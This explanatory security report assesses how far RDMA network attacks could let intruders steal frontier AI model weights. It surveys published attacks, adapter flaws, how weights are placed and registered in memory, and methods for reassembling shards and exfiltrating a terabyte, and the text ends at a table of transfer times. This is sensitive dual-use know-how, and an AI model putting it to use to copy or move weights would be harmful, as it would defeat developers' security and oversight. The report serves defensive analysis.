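# How much RDMA memory attacks matter for the theft of frontier model weights

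## How a cluster moves model weights through memory

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets one computer's network card read or write another computer's memory without using the second computer's processor. Supercomputer builders adopted it first, and cloud companies followed. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) reports that RDMA makes up as much as 70% of cloud network traffic. Companies that train and serve large AI models also rely on it, largely because their models do not fit on one chip.

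A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) are worth stealing. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which is the size that LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) gives for the open model Kimi K2. Accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic (usually GPUs), each hold far less. NVIDIA's B200 holds 186 gigabytes, according to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025). Operators therefore split the weights into shards, one per accelerator, and use a very fast network to connect the servers that hold them. RDMA runs on that network.

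RDMA's protections have weaknesses, and *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates several of them. Whether they matter for weight theft depends first on whether the weights are in memory that an RDMA request can reach.

### One RDMA read, step by step

Say that server A holds some data and server B is to fetch it.

A program on A first registers a range of memory with its adapter, the network card that carries out RDMA operations. NVIDIA, which makes the widely used ConnectX adapters, describes registration in its documentation page *Key Concepts*. The operating system checks the permissions on the memory and pins it so that it stays in place and is never moved to disk. The adapter receives a table for translating the program's addresses into physical ones. The program also sets separate permissions for remote reads and remote writes to the range. *The Computer System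 Trail* (2026) explains that the network cannot access memory that no program has registered.

Registering the memory produces a remote key, a number that every request from outside must include. The two servers set up a connection with an endpoint, called a queue pair, on each side. A's program can send B the memory's address and remote key in an ordinary message.

B's program now places a read request in the queue of its own adapter. The request contains A's address, the remote key and the spot in B's memory where the data should land. B's adapter sends the request to A's adapter, which checks it, copies the data directly from A's memory and sends the data back. B's adapter then writes the data to the requested spot. A's processor does nothing during this exchange, and according to NVIDIA's *RDMA-aware Networks Programming Guide*, such reads run "with no notification whatsoever to the remote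 host". This would help a thief, because ordinary monitoring software on A has no event to record.

An RDMA write works the same way, except that the data flows from B to A. RDMA also has a plain send operation, which is more restricted because A's program must provide a buffer beforehand and B cannot choose where in A's memory the data goes.

RDMA keeps A's processor out of the transfer for speed. Current adapters move 400 gigabits per second with delays under a microsecond, according to *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports on work at the AI company Perplexity. *fabric-lib* describes RDMA as using the operating system to set up buffers but bypassing it to move data. The operating system therefore checks access only once, when the memory is registered. After that, only the adapter checks it.

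### What the adapter checks and what it takes on trust

That check provides some protection. According to NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand, one of the networks that carry RDMA, the target's adapter validates the remote key on each request. A protection domain also ties a set of keys to a set of connections, and the adapter drops any message whose key arrives on the wrong connection. Reliable connections add a sequence number and checksums to every message. NVIDIA says the key check is built into the adapter's hardware and that an attacker with root access, meaning full administrative control of the host, cannot switch it off. But someone with root on A can register A's memory and issue fresh keys, so the check does little to protect a machine from an attacker who already has root on it, though it helps protect against other machines.

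NVIDIA describes the keys as access tokens with no cryptographic role. They travel inside the messages, and Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who designed an encrypted alternative called sRDMA, consider this weak protection because an eavesdropper on the network can easily obtain sensitive information and alter packets in transit. Zhu and colleagues write that a valid remote key and the target address are enough to read or write remote memory, with no authentication at any higher level.

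Their account differs slightly from NVIDIA's, which also requires a connection in the right protection domain. Both can be true in practice, because a protection domain is only as narrow as the application makes it. Zhu and colleagues name shared protection domains as one of the ways isolation fails. If a program puts all its peers into one domain, a key leaked from one of them works for the rest.

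RDMA came into use on scientific supercomputers, where many people run jobs but one institution owns the machines and vets the users. Oracle, which rents out AI clusters, says that InfiniBand's designers assumed a single trusted administrative domain whose users were not adversaries. Heer and colleagues point out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its access controls.

*RFC 5042* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007), an internet standard for a sister family of RDMA protocols, does consider hostile peers. It coined the term "Partial Mutual Trust" for a set of connections whose endpoints are willing to assume that none will attack the others. Everything outside the set counts as untrusted, and a server with unrelated clients would presumably treat each client that way. The standard leaves membership of the set up to the application. In a training cluster, thousands of accelerators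 work on one job for one owner, so the natural choice is to include them all. That choice is unsafe when an intruder takes over one server, or when the cluster has several tenants (customers or teams that share it) and one of them is malicious.

### The three networks of a GPU cluster

"The network" of an AI cluster is really several networks, and RDMA attacks concern mainly one of them. Oracle's division is a useful one.

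| Network | What it joins | Typical technology | RDMA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | Servers to storage, other services and sometimes the internet | Ethernet | Usually not |
| Back-end network, or fabric | Servers to one another | InfiniBand, RoCE | Yes |
| Accelerator interconnect | Accelerators within a server or a rack | NVLink, UALink, CXL | No |

Operators also keep a management network for configuring, monitoring and restarting servers, which takes no part in the computation.

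The fabric mainly uses one of two technologies, InfiniBand or RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). InfiniBand has its own switches and adapters, which a central controller called the subnet manager configures. RoCE does the same job on Ethernet equipment; its current version wraps RDMA requests in the UDP/IP packets of ordinary data-centre traffic, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes. Programs use the same interface for both, so registration and remote keys work the same way. Some clouds have built their own variants. Licker and colleagues mention Alibaba's eRDMA and Google's Falcon, and note in particular that Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter runs a proprietary protocol that delivers messages out of order. An attack that depends on details of InfiniBand's connections may not work on Amazon's adapter.

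NVLink, like RDMA, lets one chip read another's memory, but it uses no adapter or remote key. It maps a neighbouring accelerator's memory into the reader's own address space, where ordinary load and store instructions can reach it. NVLink has a short range. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as the link among accelerators in one rack and an InfiniBand-type network as the link across racks. A flaw in RDMA's key check therefore does not by itself expose memory over NVLink. But the accelerators are connected to both networks, so an adapter on the InfiniBand-type network can reach the same memory without using NVLink.

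That path is GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that lets an adapter read and write an accelerator's memory directly. Before it, data had to pass through host memory, the ordinary RAM attached to the server's processor. With it, registration covers either kind of memory, and Licker and colleagues' library uses the same call for both.

### Where the weights are

During training, each accelerator keeps its shard of the weights in its own high-bandwidth memory, along with the gradients (the corrections computed during training). Some setups store part of the weights in host memory to free accelerator memory. A network adapter can access both kinds of memory if software has registered the memory for it.

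Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of weights crossing the fabric. One group of accelerators trains the model while another runs it to produce practice answers, and after each training step the new weights must be copied from the first group to the second. Licker and colleagues send a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.3 seconds, using RDMA writes that require no action from the receiving servers. LMSYS, which publishes work on the open-source serving program SGLang, cut the same kind of transfer from 53 seconds to about 7. Its method keeps an extra copy of one 32-gigabyte inference shard in the host memory of each training process and registers that memory for RDMA once, at start-up. Even a training cluster can therefore hold weights in registered memory for as long as the job runs.

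Whether these transfers read or write remote memory matters for theft. Licker and colleagues' library offers no remote read, and a memory region that only receives updates needs only write permission. A stolen key with only that permission would let an intruder corrupt the model but not copy it. LMSYS's scheme looks more exposed because it reuses a registration mechanism that SGLang already had for reading.

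LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes that earlier mechanism, which is close to a legitimate version of what a thief would want to do. A server running a model registers the accelerator memory that holds its weights. When the operator starts another server, the new server sends the first an ordinary web request, receives the addresses and remote keys, and reads the weights directly from the first server's accelerators. The keys are therefore about as secret as the web interface that provides them. The first server keeps answering users during the transfer. For DeepSeek-R1, a model of roughly 600 gigabytes, loading time fell from several minutes to seconds.

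NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* builds the same idea into a product. It first looks for a server that already has the weights in accelerator memory and goes to storage only if there is none. It moves the 806-gibibyte DeepSeek-V4 Pro, along with some compiled code, in under 10 seconds. A large model consists of tens of thousands of separate arrays, and registering them one by one is slow, so ModelExpress has an optional mode that registers the whole memory range in a single call. Engineers chose this for speed, but it would also leave an attacker with far fewer keys to find.

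Not every system that uses RDMA exposes this much memory. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes recommendation models at ByteDance whose software registers only a pool of buffers for network messages. On one inference server the pool levelled off at about 2.2 gigabytes. Model parameters pass through those buffers between machines, but an intruder who could read the pool would get only the data in transit at the time, not a stored copy of the model. Leading AI developers publish little about how their own serving software registers memory, and their clusters could resemble either design. Which design they use is probably the most important unknown in judging the danger of an RDMA attack, more important than the brand of network.

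Weights are also exposed in transit. RoCE has no built-in encryption, so someone positioned to watch the fabric can read the traffic without a remote key. Training moves gradients and updated parameters among the servers, while inference mostly moves intermediate results. Licker and colleagues, for example, describe servers exchanging the stored context of a conversation and pieces of text on their way to different parts of the model. On a cluster used only for inference, weights rarely cross the fabric except when a server starts up or receives a new version.

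Finally, weights move to and from storage. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights on disk from which the job can resume after a failure, and finished models stay in storage until a server loads them. Cloud object stores mostly send these files over conventional web protocols, without RDMA, but some AI companies have put storage on the fabric. DeepSeek's 3FS file system, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, uses RDMA to load parameters and save checkpoints, and has reached 6.6 tebibytes per second across 180 storage servers. But a remote key refers only to a stretch of memory, so a storage server has to bring a file's data into registered memory before an adapter can fetch it. The server normally does so in response to a request that its own software can refuse. An intruder who wants a checkpoint therefore has to get past the storage software's permissions, which a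 forged RDMA read does not do.

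## What access the published RDMA attacks require

Every RDMA attack requires the attacker to already have some access, called a foothold, such as an ordinary job on a machine in the cluster or control of a network switch. Published attacks assume very different footholds, and some need so much access that an intruder who had it could take weights without the attack. Five footholds cover the cases that matter here.

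| Foothold | What the intruder has | What that already allows |
|---|---|---|
| User | An ordinary user's job on a cluster machine | Running RDMA programs, without administrative rights |
| Neighbour | Full control of a machine on the fabric that holds no weights | Sending forged packets to other machines |
| Weight-host | Full control of a machine that holds weights | Reading that machine's share of the weights |
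| Controller | Control of the job scheduler, the management network or the fabric's central controller | Placing jobs, reconfiguring machines or changing which machines can reach one another |
| Hardware | Control of a cable, a switch or an adapter's firmware (its built-in software) | Watching or altering traffic, or skipping the adapter's checks |

The footholds run roughly from weakest to strongest, though a tap on one cable may reveal less of a model than full control of one server that holds part of it. A server's administrator can normally read the shards on it directly, so an intruder with the weight-host foothold doesn't need to defeat RDMA's protections to get them. An RDMA attack would help most if it let someone with only a user or neighbour foothold read memory on a machine that holds weights.

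### ReDMArk's attackers and weaknesses

Most later work starts from ReDMArk, which Rothenberger and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2021. ReDMArk covers four attacker models, ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight mitigations, according to the workshop talk *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021). Rothenberger's team tested adapters from Broadcom and Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA).

*Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes defences that run inside network switches, explains the attacker models. One attacker can run any RDMA program on a different machine from the victim's but has no administrative rights, which is the user foothold. Another has administrative rights on such a machine and can fabricate packets, which is the neighbour foothold. ReDMArk also considers a malicious network, which takes the hardware foothold. The remaining attacker has planted malware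 inside an RDMA program and uses RDMA to send data elsewhere quietly. If that program serves a model, the malware can already read the weights, so this attacker is close to having the weight-host foothold. None of the four attackers controls the scheduler or the fabric's controller.

Six of the ten weaknesses that Taranov and Rothenberger list alongside the study's published code make it easier to guess the numbers that an adapter checks. ReDMArk found that adapters generated keys with too little randomness, restarted from the same state, and used one generator for clients that should have been separate. Memory regions tended to sit next to one another, connection numbers went up in order, and many programs started their sequence numbers at a fixed value. Xing and colleagues report that an attacker who didn't know the sequence number could try every possibility in under half a minute on either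 make of adapter.

The other four weaknesses concern what happens once an attacker has the right numbers. RDMA lacks encryption and authentication, victims have few ways to notice an attack, and many programs put all their connections into one protection domain. Some adapters also offer a mode that opens a program's whole address space to RDMA, instead of only the ranges the program chose.

The table sets out the six attacks by foothold and outcome.

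| ReDMArk attack | Foothold | Outcome | What the victim's setup had to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised memory access | User | Reads or alters memory meant for another client | Connections from the attacker, one shared protection domain, guessable keys and addresses |
| Packet injection by impersonation | Neighbour | Alters memory | RoCE without encryption, guessable connection details |
| Breaking a connection with invalid packets | Neighbour | Disrupts | The same as for packet injection |
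| Using up the available connections | User | Disrupts | No limit on how many connections one client opens |
| Overloading the adapter | User | Disrupts; cuts other clients' read speed eight to ten times | Unlimited requests from the attacker |
| Using RDMA from inside an infected program | Close to weight-host | Carries data out | A program that the attacker has already compromised |

Unauthorised memory access is the attack most relevant to weights. The attacker connects to a server program normally, then uses a guessed key to reach memory that the program had opened for someone else. The connection is the attacker's own, so the adapter sends the data back to the attacker. The attacker needs no administrative rights.

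However, the victim's software must accept a connection from the attacker's job, keep its clients in the same protection domain, and have granted remote read permission on the targeted memory.

Rothenberger and colleagues looked at open-source RDMA projects and found that many used a single protection domain. Xing and colleagues then checked 13 public RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows, a feature that can restrict a permission to one connection. Both surveys are older than the weight-transfer software that AI companies now run, so they offer no direct evidence about it, but they suggest that programmers leave RDMA's finer protections off unless they have a particular reason to use them.

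### NeVerMore and forged packets

A server that rejects unknown clients blocks the attack just described. An intruder would then have to impersonate a client the server already trusts. ReDMArk's impersonation method required administrative rights and worked on RoCE but not on InfiniBand.

*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits. It showed that an ordinary user could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the local adapter, including those belonging to the operating system's kernel. The attack worked on both InfiniBand and RoCE. By design, the adapters let two programs on one machine target the same remote connection, and an RDMA packet identifies its destination connection but not its source. The receiving adapter therefore cannot tell a forged packet from a genuine one.

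The team examined 31 adapters of five models, three from Mellanox (ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx) and two from Broadcom. All five assigned connection numbers in a predictable order.

The researchers tested their attacks on NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that lets one server use a solid-state drive in another as if the drive were its own. They used the two most popular implementations, one in the Linux kernel and one in SPDK, a storage toolkit that runs outside the kernel. The storage server accepted connections only from legitimate clients, and the attacker could not eavesdrop.

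NeVerMore considers two attackers. The local user has an ordinary account on one of the two machines in the victim's connection and shares that machine's physical adapter. This is a user foothold, but it has to be on one of those two machines. The remote administrator controls some other machine on the network, which is the neighbour foothold. The results below depend on whether the operator has turned on IPsec, a standard that encrypts and authenticates traffic between two network addresses.

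| NeVerMore attack on storage | Local user | Remote administrator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged storage request | Works, even with IPsec | Works without IPsec | Alters any block on the remote drive |
| Forged storage response | Works, even with IPsec | Works without IPsec | Corrupts data on its way to the drive |
| Overwriting a program's buffers | Works, even with IPsec | Works without IPsec | Gives the client false data |
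| Using up the available connections | Works, even with IPsec | Does not work | Disrupts |
| Forged congestion notices | Does not work | Works on RoCE without IPsec | Slows a connection almost to a halt |
| Forged disconnection requests | Works, even with IPsec | Works, even with IPsec | Disrupts |
| Invalid packets | Works, even with IPsec | Works without IPsec | Disrupts |

IPsec does not stop the local user's attacks because it protects the path between two machines, and every user of an adapter shares that path. The local user's forged packets therefore get the same protection as genuine ones. InfiniBand does not support IPsec, so a remote administrator attacking over InfiniBand does not have to get past it.

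NeVerMore describes its main result as unauthorised block access to storage. In its tests, the attacker altered data or disrupted service but never read out the drive's contents. The paper therefore demonstrates a way to damage model checkpoints stored on such a drive, but leaves open whether an attacker could steal them by the same route.

Forged RDMA requests may be harder to use for stealing data than for altering it, because an adapter sends its response to the connection the request appears to come from. Taranov and colleagues noticed this as a practical nuisance, since their forged connection never received any acknowledgements. This hardly matters for a forged write, which has already changed the data. But the response to a forged read contains the data the intruder wants, and it would presumably go to the genuine client, so the intruder would also need a way to intercept it. Xing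 and colleagues describe packet injection as giving unauthorised access to memory and do not separate reads from writes, a distinction that is crucial for weight theft because theft depends on reads.

NeVerMore also shows that an attack's success depends heavily on how the victim registers memory. The Linux storage driver opens memory to RDMA for a single operation and closes it immediately afterwards. SPDK registers its memory once and reuses a single key for all of it, at an address that does not change by default. Overwriting SPDK's buffers was practical, but the Linux driver was vulnerable only in very specific settings. LMSYS's method and ModelExpress's optional single registration resemble SPDK's approach to registration, and all three are meant to avoid the overhead of registering memory repeatedly.

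InfiniBand's subnet manager gives every adapter port its address, and administrators generally believed that nothing else could. NeVerMore reports that someone with administrative rights on one machine could briefly give its port another port's address. The subnet manager detected and corrected the change, but this could take several seconds, which was long enough to inject packets. A neighbour foothold on InfiniBand can therefore briefly give an attacker a little of the controller's power.

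### Attacks on tenants who share an adapter

In NeVerMore's local-user attack, the attacker and victim shared an adapter directly. Cloud operators often split a physical adapter into several virtual ones, called virtual functions, and give one to each tenant. NeVerMore assumes that the attacker and victim are not separated this way, so its results do not show that an ordinary tenant can inject packets across virtual functions.

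*Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) tested what a tenant can do when the split is in place. The tests used two servers with NVIDIA's BlueField-3, an adapter with its own processor cores, and gave each container (an isolated package of software) its own virtual function. The attacker needed one container on the victim's machine and another elsewhere, both with ordinary user access. The attacker sent large numbers of legitimate requests, which cut a victim's bandwidth by about 94%, from 26.61 to 1.64 gigabits per second. In other tests, the victim's delays rose by up to 1,117 times.

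This attack causes only disruption. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept to the rules of the RDMA protocol and did not try to read or change another container's memory. They showed that virtual functions fail to divide the adapter's capacity fairly, but did not test whether virtual functions keep the containers' memory separate.

*MTRDMA*, published in November 2026, addresses the related problem of how to stop one tenant from using up the adapter resources that others need to set up connections. Four years earlier, *NeVerMore* had found that any local user could exhaust these resources because the limits applied to the whole machine, not to each user. Linux already had a feature for setting per-user limits, but *NeVerMore* reported that few administrators knew of it.

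Tenants can also use timing to learn which memory other people have been using, though not the numbers stored there. Adapters keep recently used address tables in a small memory of their own and fetch the rest from the server's main memory, which takes longer. In *Pythia* (2019), Tsai and Payer used this delay as a side channel, meaning a source of information that the designers did not intend. The attack requires only a user foothold.

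### Flaws in the adapters themselves

The recent findings with the most serious potential for theft are bugs in particular products. They could undo the separation that virtual functions provide.

In July 2026, two closely related flaws in NVIDIA's ConnectX and BlueField adapters became public, each with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one of them. A local user with a virtual function can make the adapter write outside the memory it should be using, and may then be able to run code on the adapter. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608 · Nvidia · Connect+1* (2026) describes the other, which a tenant could reach from an ordinary virtual machine or container.

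If these flaws work as described, they would let an intruder with user-level access run code on the adapter. The adapter checks remote keys, so that code could presumably skip the check. How much memory the intruder could then read would depend partly on the server's IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can access. Zhu and colleagues list weak IOMMU enforcement as one way RDMA isolation can fail. On a server that uses GPUDirect RDMA, the exposed memory can include accelerator memory.

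An intruder who takes over an adapter can use it against memory in the same server, so to reach weights this way, the intruder's job has to be running on a machine that holds them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note in *CloakLM* that companies usually serve large models on dedicated machines, because the models leave no room for other customers. On a machine without weights, a captured adapter would let the intruder forge traffic much as an administrator there could, but without needing administrative rights. The intruder would still face all the difficulties of reading memory with forged packets.

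Other adapter flaws need different access. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* reports a bug in the part of BlueField-3 that presents virtual network cards to tenants. The bug, which also has a score of 9.0, lets an attacker write chosen data to unintended places in memory and possibly run code. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) gives 28 July as the date of a round of fixes for BlueField and ConnectX products.

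An earlier case gives some idea of how slowly a fix can spread. On 21 October 2025, NVIDIA announced updates for a flaw that allowed code execution through the adapters' management interface, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), which offers firmware that fixes the same flaw in the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 adapters in its servers, first appeared on 3 March 2026. An operator that waited for Dell's version therefore remained exposed for more than four months. Installing a fix also takes time. *MTRDMA* points out that large operators run kernels their vendors have validated, and that any change requires a long revalidation.

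The operating system's RDMA software has bugs of its own. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53186* describes one in a Linux component that connects to storage over RDMA. An intruder who controls the storage server can send an overlong response that makes the client read past the end of a buffer. The attacker therefore needs a neighbour foothold, and the victim must already be a client of that server. Red Hat lists reading memory among the technical impacts, but the result it describes is read faults and possibly a crash. It does not describe the client sending its memory back to the attacker.

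All these entries describe what an attacker might achieve. None reports a theft of weights.

### Has anyone taken a model's weights this way?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that extracts a large model's weights from accelerator memory over RDMA. ReDMArk and NeVerMore predate today's systems for serving large models and targeted general RDMA programs and storage.

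Newer research on stealing weights from accelerators has used routes other than RDMA. Jain and colleagues name RDMA as one way to reach weights, but the attacks they test go through PCIe, the connection between an accelerator and its host. *GPUBreach* (2026) raises an attacker's privileges on a GPU without involving a network adapter. It uses Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to them.

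The lack of a demonstration is fairly weak evidence that the theft is impossible. Legitimate software already copies whole models from one server's accelerators to another's over RDMA, so the hardware can make the transfer. Academic researchers seldom have a frontier developer's cluster to experiment on, and a developer that found such a vulnerability in its own systems would have good reason not to disclose it.

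ReDMArk's unauthorised read works only if the attacker can guess the memory's keys and addresses and the target's software accepts the attacker's connection. No published test seems to measure how easily an outsider could guess the keys and addresses of weights in accelerator memory. Nor has anyone publicly shown that the software in use at a leading AI company would accept a connection from an unrelated job.

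### Which of the older findings still hold

The protocol's own weaknesses have persisted. RDMA still had no built-in encryption in May 2026, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*. Its packets also lack a field that identifies the sender's connection, and the NeVerMore team wrote that adding one would require changing the InfiniBand specification, which RoCE also follows. They suggested a simpler firmware change that would forbid two local connections with the same destination, but warned that it could slow down connections and reveal their destinations to an attacker.

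Heer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that RoCE's keys and sequence checks were insufficient and that hijacking a connection was simple. They based this on the earlier research and did not repeat the attacks on newer hardware. Their claim shows that specialists regard the problem as unsolved, but it adds no new measurements.

The newest adapter tested in NeVerMore was a 25-gigabit-per-second version of the ConnectX-6 Dx. AI clusters now use the much faster ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8. NVIDIA could have made these newer adapters' keys and connection numbers harder to guess without changing the protocol, but no published test appears to show whether it did.

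The remaining weaknesses are in software and configuration. In 2021, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed mitigations that work on existing RDMA networks, including ways to randomise the identifiers that attackers guess. Some operators have acted on the general problem. Oracle, for instance, says it has added checks on identity and network topology to make impersonation harder on its InfiniBand clusters, so a forged packet that works in a university laboratory may well fail there.

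An AI developer can assess its exposure to the attack that matters most for reading weights by checking whether its weight servers accept RDMA connections from unrelated jobs, whether they place all their peers in one protection domain, and whether the memory that holds the weights permits remote reads. These are properties of the developer's own software, so it can check them without waiting for anyone to retest the adapters.

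## From reading memory to holding a complete copy of the model

If an intruder finds a weight server that accepts their connection and permits remote reads, each read returns a block of bytes from that one machine's memory. To steal a working model, the intruder still has to find the weights among everything else in memory, collect every shard, put the pieces in order and get the result out of the data centre.

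Running the model also requires its architecture, meaning the number and type of its layers and how they connect, but this is probably a smaller obstacle. The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights, and it considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is a small piece of information that many employees need (RAND, 2024). A thief might also be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

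### Collecting every shard

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte (TB). If the operator splits it evenly over 16 accelerators in two servers, each accelerator holds 62.5 gigabytes (GB) and each server holds 500 GB.

An intruder with full control of one of these servers can read half the model without an RDMA attack, but half a model is nearly useless. Operators often split each layer across all the accelerators, in which case the intruder gets half of every layer. If each server instead holds its own set of layers, the intruder gets only half the layers. Either way, the intruder still needs the other server's 500 GB. An RDMA attack could help, because two servers that share a model normally have connections to each other already. But those connections may give access only to the buffers for intermediate results, and not to the weights.

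An intruder who controls neither server has more to do, because serving software usually registers each accelerator's memory separately. The intruder needs at least 16 remote keys with matching addresses, and perhaps tens of thousands if the software registers every array on its own. Failing to read even one accelerator leaves the copy incomplete, but a busy service runs many identical copies of its model, and the intruder can take a missing shard from any copy that has the same version and is split the same way. If a flaw in the adapter makes the keys predictable, an intruder who has read one accelerator can probably read the rest by the same method.

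With newer hardware, a model fits on fewer machines. Eight of the B200 accelerators described earlier have 1,488 GB of memory in total, so a single server could hold the whole 1 TB model and have almost 490 GB left for users' conversations. An attacker with full control of that server would have access to the complete model.

Rack-scale systems such as NVIDIA's NVL72 join 72 accelerators with NVLink. Spread evenly, the example model takes up about 14 GB on each. A program that runs across the whole rack can read the memory of other accelerators over NVLink, so an intruder who controls that program doesn't need RDMA. RDMA remains one of the few ways in for an intruder outside the rack, but the attack is no easier than on a smaller system because the model is spread over 72 memories instead of 16.

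### Finding the weights and putting them in order

An intruder first has to know which machines run the model, and RDMA adapters can leak this. *Invisible Probe* (2021) showed that an attacker could send requests to an adapter in a remote server, measure the delays, and work out which machine-learning model a GPU there was running. The attack requires the adapter and the GPU to share a PCIe switch, and it reveals none of the model's weights.

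A machine's accelerator memory holds conversations, intermediate results and program code as well as weights, so an intruder who can read it must still find the weights. This takes little work with the list of addresses and keys that servers exchange for legitimate weight transfers, because the list describes where the arrays are. But an intruder who has only guessed the key to one large range gets unlabeled bytes.

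Jain and colleagues argue in their June 2026 paper, *CloakLM*, that raw bytes are enough. Popular serving software puts weights in large unbroken stretches of memory, loads them in the order of the model's layers and then leaves them where they are. Jain and colleagues found that more than 90% of the address ranges sat on contiguous physical memory in two models they measured. A thief can use that regularity to work out where one layer ends and the next begins.

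The paper describes three attackers. The first controls another tenant's machine, or a host that isn't serving the model, and reaches the weights over a shared network or through modified drivers. The paper lists badly separated RDMA regions as one of this attacker's routes. The second controls an accelerator that belongs to someone else but is on the same NVLink network or fabric. The third has physical access to the hardware.

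The evidence is strongest for the third attacker. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, put a commercial PCIe analyser between a computer and its graphics card and recorded the traffic while the card classified one image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and many arrived out of order. Using a database they had prepared to match the programs running on the card to types of layer, they rebuilt three small image-recognition models in 5 to 17 minutes each. The copies matched the originals' accuracy on 10,000 test images. The attack was designed to be carried out by a customer who buys a device with a model inside it, and it was tested on consumer cards, whereas a data centre is harder to get into. A large language model also crosses PCIe mainly when the server loads it, so a thief who installs the analyser later has to wait for a restart.

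For the first attacker, Jain and colleagues rely on *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which they describe as showing that an uninvolved host can copy a GPU's entire memory at high speed. Zhang's team demonstrated only that two cooperating programs can signal to each other across the partitions of a GPU divided among several tenants with an NVIDIA feature. The programs do this through a small cache of address translations that the tenants still share, at up to 31 kilobits per second. One of the programs must already be running on the victim's side, for instance as malware hidden in machine-learning software.

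Zhang and colleagues also copied whole GPU memories to study how GPUs organise addresses. They did this by adding a function to the NVIDIA driver on the GPU's own host. An intruder who can do that already has the weight-host foothold. Jain and colleagues exclude such an attacker because they assume that the serving host and its drivers are sound.

They cite ReDMArk for the second attacker, the one on the same NVLink network, but it doesn't support the claim. In ReDMArk, Rothenberger and colleagues studied InfiniBand and RoCE adapters, and none of the ten weaknesses and six attacks that Taranov and Rothenberger list concerns NVLink or any other link between GPUs. NVLink doesn't use remote keys, so the findings don't apply to it. ReDMArk does support the narrower claim that a machine on an RDMA network may be able to read memory it shouldn't.

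### What CloakLM measured

CloakLM, the software-only defence that Jain and colleagues propose, makes the layout of memory irregular. It loads the layers in random order, so their addresses no longer follow their order in the model. It scatters the physical memory behind each array in 2-megabyte pieces, and can repeat this while the model is running. It also fills idle PCIe capacity with dummy traffic to slow anyone copying data over the same link.

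The researchers tested it on L40S GPUs, which have 46 GB of memory each, against two attacks.

- **A memory dump.** The attacker knew the model's architecture and had one correct input and output to check against. The researchers grouped the dumped memory into contiguous segments and tried different orders until the model gave the right answer. Without the defence they could rebuild up to 11 GB in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time.
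- **PCIe eavesdropping.** The researchers had no analyser, so they recorded transfers in software and generated the traffic that an analyser would have seen. They recovered a small yes-or-no image classifier perfectly. With the layers shuffled, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than tossing a coin.

The dummy traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 GB over PCIe from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes. It also slowed model loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. Shuffling took 1.5 to 3 seconds and had no measurable effect on the speed of answers if the operator did it only occasionally.

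These results support the claim about regular layouts, but only at a small scale. The 11 GB that the researchers rebuilt is less than a fifth of one 62.5 GB shard in the example above. Trying one order after another is also a crude method. A patient thief might do better, whether or not the defence is in place, by looking for statistical similarities between neighbouring pieces of a matrix. Jain and colleagues say that they aim to make theft harder, and that determined attackers may eventually get around the scrambling.

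None of the experiments involved RDMA or NVLink, and CloakLM would probably protect less against an RDMA read than against a memory dump. A dump shows physical memory, where CloakLM has scattered the pieces of the model. An RDMA read uses the program's own addresses, so the adapter's translation table would put the pieces back in order, as it does for a legitimate reader. This would spare a thief much of the laborious reconstruction that the PCIe and memory-dump attacks required, though the layers would still be in shuffled order.

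### Changing weights and fixed weights

Jain and colleagues left training out of their study, partly because weights keep changing during training and partly because developers train models on clusters they control more tightly. For inference, a developer copies a finished model to many servers, often rented, and each server keeps the same weights in memory while it answers millions of requests.

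A thief can read a fixed copy a little at a time, go back for missed pieces, and send each piece out before fetching the next, so they never need to store the whole model inside the data centre.

During training, the same approach would mix weights from different points in the run. Reading 1 TB at 400 gigabits per second takes 20 seconds, and the training job may update the weights several times in that time. Successive versions differ only slightly, so a copy made that quickly might still work fairly well. A copy made over nine days would combine versions that differ greatly. A thief in a training cluster would therefore want to copy everything fast, and would need somewhere to hide a terabyte until they could send it out.

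Checkpoints partly remove this difficulty because a saved copy doesn't change, but a forged RDMA read doesn't bypass the storage server's own permissions. A training cluster may still be the more attractive target because it can hold a model that its developer hasn't released yet.

### Getting a terabyte out

The time needed to move a model is its size in bits divided by the link speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

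| Speed | Where a thief might meet it | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | One adapter on the fabric | 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | A modest internet connection | 2.2 hours |
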